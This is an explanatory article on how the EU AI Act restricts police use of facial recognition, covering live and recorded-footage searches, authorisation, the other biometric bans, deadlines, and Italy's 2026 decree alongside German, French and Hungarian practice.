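**The fundamental rights impact assessment.** The police must complete this assessment before they use the system. It describes the technology and the reference database, how often the police expect to use the system, how staff will check its results, and the risks to the people affected, including the target, everyone in the database and passers-by. The Commission expects a general assessment before the system first goes into service, with the details of each case following in the request to the judge. A force that has done the general assessment therefore doesn't have to delay an urgent search for a missing child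 to prepare one. In an emergency, the Act relaxes the rules on registration and authorisation but not the requirement for an assessment, so a force without one must still complete it first. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that police would depend on a template which the Commission had yet to publish.

The police must register the system in an EU database before using it. Law enforcement entries go into a secure section that the public cannot see. In an urgent case, police can start using the system first but must then register it without undue delay.

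**Prior authorisation.** Under Article 5(3), a judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, in a binding decision. The judge or authority needs objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary, proportionate, and limited to what is strictly necessary in duration, area and targets. The European Commission infers from the Court of Justice's case law that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough to give this approval.

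Police may start using the system without authorisation if urgency makes it "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain it first. They must then request authorisation without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. Suppose the duty judge does not answer at 16:40, two more trains are about to leave, and the police switch the system on. If the judge calls back at 17:15, the police cannot wait until the next afternoon to ask. If the judge had been available at 16:40, they could not have relied on urgency.

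If the judge refused authorisation, for example because the police had switched on cameras at every station in the region, the police would have to stop immediately and delete all the data and results. According to the Commission, this includes the facial templates of passers-by and any reference database the police built for the search. The police would have to delete even a correct match, so prosecutors could lose evidence against the abductor. If the police challenge the refusal, a trustee may keep the data until there is a final decision, normally without giving the police access.

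**No adverse decision on the output alone.** Assume instead that the judge approves the search at 17:30. Twenty minutes later, the system flags a girl standing with a man at the third stop. She may be the missing child or another girl going home with her father. Police may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely because of the system's output, so they cannot arrest the man on the alert alone. They can send officers to speak to the two of them and compare the girl with the photograph. The Act's high-risk rules also generally require two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but that duty does not apply until December 2027.

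If the girl is the missing child, the search has achieved its objective. The police should switch the system off, even though the authorisation runs until midnight, because using it is no longer strictly necessary. If the man escapes, a live search for him would have a different objective and probably need its own authorisation.

**Notification and annual reports.** For each use, Article 5(4) requires the police to notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Under paragraphs 6 and 7, these authorities report every year to the Commission, which publishes its own annual report based on the combined figures. The national reports must include the number of decisions on authorisation requests and their results. None of the reports may include sensitive operational data, which the Commission thinks could include the locations and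 cameras used. The public would therefore learn how many searches judges had approved, but probably not where they took place.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that these overlapping requirements leave very little room for live identification, by design. That seems right before a search, when police must comply with a national law, complete their own assessment and get approval from an independent judge. The controls afterwards are weaker. Article 5 does not require police to tell people they were scanned, so they will seldom know they have grounds to complain.

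### The other biometric bans

The Act bans three other practices that involve biometric data. Unlike the ban on live identification, these bans also cover selling the systems, and they apply to companies as well as public bodies.

Article 5(1)(e) bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, which the European Commission compares to a vacuum cleaner because it absorbs as much as possible. The ban does not cover collecting pictures of one wanted criminal, because that is targeted. A company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has covered everyone. Under the AI Act, it can keep a database that it built before the ban took effect if it stops expanding it through untargeted scraping. Data protection law still applies to such a database, and in the Commission's view no legal basis in that law could justify the scraping. The ban does not cover voice recordings,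 nor does it cover images that developers use only to train or test a model without identifying anyone.

Article 5(1)(g) bans inferring sensitive traits from biometric data. The listed traits are race, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. A platform may not guess users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages, and a system that claims to detect someone's race from their voice is also illegal. The ban does not cover eye colour, age or sex, so an advertising screen that guesses a shopper's age remains legal under this provision. Police may still label or filter images they hold lawfully, for example to identify victims in child abuse material.

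Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education. The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices and gestures. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its presenters smile, but not to infer that they are happy. A system that warns a tired pilot is allowed because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. Lawmakers justified the ban partly by doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts apply equally outside work and school, but police may still screen the emotions of a football crowd, subject to the high-risk rules. They may not use the results to trigger live identification of suspected hooligans.

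### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The table follows the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5, including the limits on live identification |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaching them |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans that the 2026 amendments added |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for biometric systems, including the check by two people |

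The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The percentage could deter a large technology company, but a police force has no turnover, so court action may matter more against the police. The European Commission considers that the bans have direct effect, which means people can rely on them in national courts and ask for an injunction. They could already do so in the six months before penalties applied.

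The Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, but left the rules on live identification unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the text, shows no changes to those rules in point (h) and paragraphs 2 to 7. A smaller amendment, to Article 27, lets police reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment.

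## Recorded footage, national laws and the Italian case

The ban in Article 5 does not prevent police who miss a suspect on live cameras from searching the recording afterwards. The AI Act classes such searches, known as post remote biometric identification (post RBI), as high-risk and sets special conditions for police in Article 26(10).

Article 26(10) covers searches for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence. Police must request authorisation in advance, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. A judicial authority can grant it, as can an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. Unlike the rule on live use, Article 26(10) does not require the administrative authority to be independent. Police do not have to show urgency to start a search before requesting authorisation. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search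 at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

Police need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films an unknown man breaking into a shop, detectives may compare his face with their database of police photographs. Once they have his name, they need authorisation to trace his movements over the past month through the city's station cameras. The exemption makes sense for a burglar caught on film, but naming an unknown face is probably the most common reason for police to use the technology, so no judge will review many of these searches. "Potential suspect" is also a vague term after a riot, when police may want to name everyone who stood near a burning car.

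Each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. Article 26(10) also forbids police from using post RBI in an untargeted way, without a link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person. The article doesn't list serious offences or set a minimum sentence, so police may search recordings for a burglar even though they could not use live RBI to find one. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. They must record each use in the police file and report every year to the data protection and market surveillance authorities. Member States may adopt stricter rules.

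### The high-risk rules and their start date

The other high-risk duties apply to RBI in general, including systems that private companies use. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system, build in automatic logging and pass a conformity assessment. Organisations that use a system must assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

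The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page from its AI Act help desk, gives examples of what falls inside and outside the high-risk category. Ceiling cameras in a stadium are high-risk if police later compare the recorded faces with a database to find offenders. A system for identifying a suspected burglar from a camera on private property is also high-risk, because the category is not limited to public places. Software that follows a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing and body outline is not, because it does not match biometric features. The Commission also excludes software that groups the faces in crime-scene material without comparing them with an outside database. Police could therefore use such software to establish that the same unknown woman appears in forty clips without triggering the rules on identification.

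These duties, including those in Article 26(10), apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities longer, until 2 August 2030, to make systems already in use comply with it. Until the rules apply, police searches of recorded footage remain subject to national law and the Law Enforcement Directive's test of strict necessity.

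The AI Act requires high-risk systems used by police to go through conformity assessments, as in other sectors. In urgent cases, police may put a system into service without an assessment, but they must then request permission. Antigone, an Italian association that campaigns on criminal justice, overstates this exception when it objects that police need not put high-risk systems through the assessments.

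### Whether delay protects anyone

Parliament's 2023 text would have banned most post RBI, and the academics who advised it in 2021 wanted the same rules for searches of live and recorded footage. Their case is strongest where police keep footage for a long time. An archive lets police reconstruct where someone went last month, whom they met and which clinic they visited, whereas a live system can find people only where they are now. Police can also repeat the search whenever they have a new name or better software, and people can no longer avoid the cameras that recorded them.

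Supporters of the lighter rules reply that searches of recorded footage usually start from a crime and a face, and leave officers time to reject a doubtful match. These searches also matter to victims, since a recording may be the only evidence of who attacked them. In *Dubbi e perplessità sull'utilizzo investigativo e probatorio dei sistemi automatici*, an article in an Italian criminal law journal, Triggiani (2026) finds that facial recognition has extraordinary investigative potential but carries a risk of abuse and harm to fundamental rights.

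The reply is much less convincing for tracing a person through weeks of footage or naming everyone in a crowd. Article 26(10) partly addresses this by requiring authorisation for the trace and forbidding untargeted searches. But because it regulates searches, it does little to limit how many faces the authorities collect beforehand. The dispute in Italy centred on this gap.

### Why each country needs its own law

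The AI Act lets each country decide by law whether its police may use live identification, because policing is mainly a national responsibility and the governments negotiating the Act disagreed about whether to use the technology at all.

Critics object that a person's protection then depends on which country they are in, since one country may allow police to scan faces live while its neighbour forbids it. Differences in criminal law widen the gap. The safeguards also depend on courts and data protection authorities, which are more independent in some countries than in others.

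The Act's limits apply everywhere, so countries that don't opt in offer more protection than it requires, which gives little reason to object to the opt-in. The opt-in also requires a government to write down its plans and defend them in public. Unequal enforcement is a more serious problem. Two countries with identical laws may protect people very differently if, in one of them, courts rarely refuse requests and the data protection authority lacks staff.

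### Italy before the decree

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected SARI Real Time, a system that the Interior Ministry wanted to use to compare faces in a chosen area with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people. The Garante found that no law provided a sufficient basis for the system and warned that it could turn surveillance of particular individuals into surveillance of everyone. Police kept SARI Enterprise, a separate tool that the Garante had approved in 2018 for comparing a photograph with their records.

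Later in 2021 the Italian parliament suspended new video surveillance with facial recognition in public places. Policing was exempt, but generally needed the Garante's approval. Parliament later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. In 2025 the Garante demanded that cameras at Rome's Olympic Stadium be suspended. By then the government was preparing to supply the missing legal basis. In September 2025 parliament passed a general law on AI, Law 132, which instructed the government to write detailed rules for the police.

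### The draft of June 2026

The government sent its draft to parliament on 24 June 2026, and the Camera dei deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) contains the full text. The draft used all three exceptions but divided them between two procedures.

| | Prevention and searches for missing people | Criminal investigations |
|---|---|---|
| People police may look for | People linked to a specific threat; missing people; victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Suspects and fugitives in cases of listed offences; victims, within criminal proceedings |
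| Who authorises | The chief prosecutor of the district | A judge, at the prosecutor's request |
| Longest period | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable |
| Urgent cases | Police tell the prosecutor, orally if necessary, and request authorisation within 24 hours; the prosecutor decides within another 24 | The prosecutor orders the search, or police start it and ask the prosecutor within 12 hours; the request reaches the judge within 24 hours, and the judge has another 48 |

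Police could run a preventive search for two days before the prosecutor decided, or an urgent search for a suspect for three days before a judge did. This is compatible with the AI Act, which sets a deadline for requesting authorisation but not for deciding on the request. The draft set no limit on renewals, so an authorisation could be renewed for months as long as its conditions were still met.

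The prosecutor's role in authorising live use drew the most criticism. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains that a neutral judge gives this kind of authorisation elsewhere in Italian criminal procedure, whereas the prosecutor represents one side. The European Commission's guidelines also cast doubt on the independence of prosecutors who supervise the investigation.

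The arrangement nevertheless has a precedent in Italy's rules on preventive wiretaps, from which the draft borrowed. A prosecutor also authorises those wiretaps, and their results cannot serve as evidence at trial. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from the government, so there is good reason to think them independent of the police and ministers. A judge would still be the safer choice. A prosecutor who hears of a planned attack will want to stop it and may later have to prosecute the people involved, which makes it hard to give proper weight to the interests of the thousands of passers-by.

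The dispute about recorded footage concerned Article 10 of the draft. Police could use facial recognition on recordings only after an offence or attempted offence, and only to identify people already suspected on the basis of video or photographs and other objective evidence. They did not need approval from a judge or prosecutor. The article also banned general or indiscriminate identification.

Its third paragraph, however, dealt with places and events that raised public order concerns. Cameras there would process the face of everyone who entered and store the biometric data in a local database, along with the person's name and any assigned seat, taken from a scan of the ticket. After an offence, police could compare the suspect's face with the database. The database would delete each entry after seven days. Stadium managers and event organisers could pay for the equipment and lend it to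 the police free of charge.

At a match with 60,000 spectators, the system would record everyone's face and name before anyone had done anything wrong. If a spectator threw a flare, police would have that person's name and seat number within minutes of starting the search. This would probably deter some violence, but the same method would also work at a concert or a ticketed political rally, where people have a stronger interest in staying anonymous.

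The draft also seemed to contradict itself. It defined untargeted scraping, which the AI Act bans, to include the indiscriminate collection of faces from camera footage, yet it proposed collecting every visitor's face for a recognition database. The government could argue that collection limited to one event, one purpose and seven days is not indiscriminate. That argument has some merit against the charge of scraping, but the Law Enforcement Directive would still require police to show that they strictly needed every spectator's biometric data.

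### Objections and defence

Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, welcomed the idea of regulating police use of AI but warned that exceptions, ambiguities and weak controls could make European guarantees, already weakened by the Digital Omnibus, ineffective. The paper singled out the databases of everyone attending public events. At parliamentary hearings in July, Micozzi (2026), in *Relazione per l'audizione*, argued that the draft decree did not fully follow the criteria parliament had set in Law 132. Italy's Constitutional Court can strike down a decree that departs from those criteria.

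*Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), another paper submitted to the Chamber of Deputies, raised the same constitutional question and criticised the oral procedure in urgent cases. It also discussed introducing an annual report to parliament and removing drug trafficking from the offences that justify live searches. Italy could make both changes under the AI Act, which allows national rules to be narrower than its own.

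On 30 July a European Commission spokesperson said that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces is a prohibited practice. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Introdotte più tutele, cosa cambia* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as adding that the Commission did not want AI used to monitor people's daily movements. The statement did not legally halt Italy's plans, although Magenta (2026), in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, presented it as doing so. It also left out the Act's exceptions on which most of the Italian rules on live use relied. It did add pressure on a government whose parties disagreed. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, describes a week of friction between Fratelli d'Italia, the prime minister's party, and its partner Forza Italia.

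The government replied that Italy would continue to respect European law. Its explanatory report, *Relazione illustrativa atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), presents the decree as adapting Italian law to the AI Act. Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, said that the decree left nothing automatic to AI. The draft required qualified staff to review results before police acted on them, and the authorities to keep tamper-proof logs for five years. These controls reduce the risk of wrongful arrests and secret searches, but they do not answer the objection to recording every visitor's face, because that objection concerns people nobody is searching for.

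### What changed in August

The Council of Ministers approved a revised decree on 4 August. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that it provides for checks by a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archives, and the deletion of images after seven days. Sky TG24 also reports a stronger role for the Garante. According to Sisto and Italian news agencies, police would have to build a separate reference database for each live search and delete it when the authorisation expired.

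The reports conflict on who authorises live searches. Sky TG24 describes the double check as new, but Il Post, relying on the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, reports that the procedure had not changed and that the prosecutor still decides. Sisto said that control would be divided in different ways between prosecutors and judges, but did not explain how. Both reports could be accurate, because the June draft already sent preventive searches to a prosecutor and investigative ones to a judge. If the "double check" refers to that division, the August changes did not resolve the main objection to the procedure.

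The final text is Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the decree was published on 15 September and enters into force on 30 September. Live identification requires authorisation from the "judicial authority", a term that in Italy can include prosecutors as well as judges.

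The scheme for events survived in some form in the published decree. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the decree, the authorities may link images of faces to the identity data on tickets at certain places and events, use facial recognition after an offence, and keep the data for seven days. The summary refers to images, whereas the June draft referred to biometric data. If the final wording makes the same distinction, police may have to wait for an offence before they turn the photographs into searchable templates. That would be an improvement, because the system would not measure the faces of a peaceful crowd, although the authorities would still hold a named photograph of everyone who attended.

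On 1 October, the day after the decree took effect, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had begun to deploy the technology and that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance in Europe. Given the timing, "switches on" may refer to the new legal power rather than to particular cameras. The June draft also left important details, including minimum accuracy for live systems, to later ministerial decrees. It gave the Interior Ministry three months to set out how the event databases would work. If the published decree kept that period, the deadline is the end of December 2026.

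### Germany, France and Hungary

Rules can differ even within one country, as in Germany, where the states have their own police laws. Hesse amended its law in December 2024 to allow live facial recognition, and in July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using it around the main railway station. They may use it to look for missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat. Police in other German states might have no such power.

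France chose a narrower approach for the 2024 Olympics. Its law of May 2023 let police test software that alerts officers to events such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag, but excluded facial recognition and any other biometric identification.

Hungary, by contrast, allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. In March 2025 its parliament gave them this power when it banned assemblies that breach the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. A very large crowd still attended Budapest Pride that June, and police later announced that they would not act against participants.

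Attending a banned march is a petty offence in Hungary and is not in Annex II, so police could not lawfully have scanned the marchers live to fine them. Identifying them from recordings the next day would have fallen outside the ban on live scanning. It would probably breach Article 26(10), which requires a link to a criminal offence or one of the other listed grounds, but that rule does not apply until December 2027.
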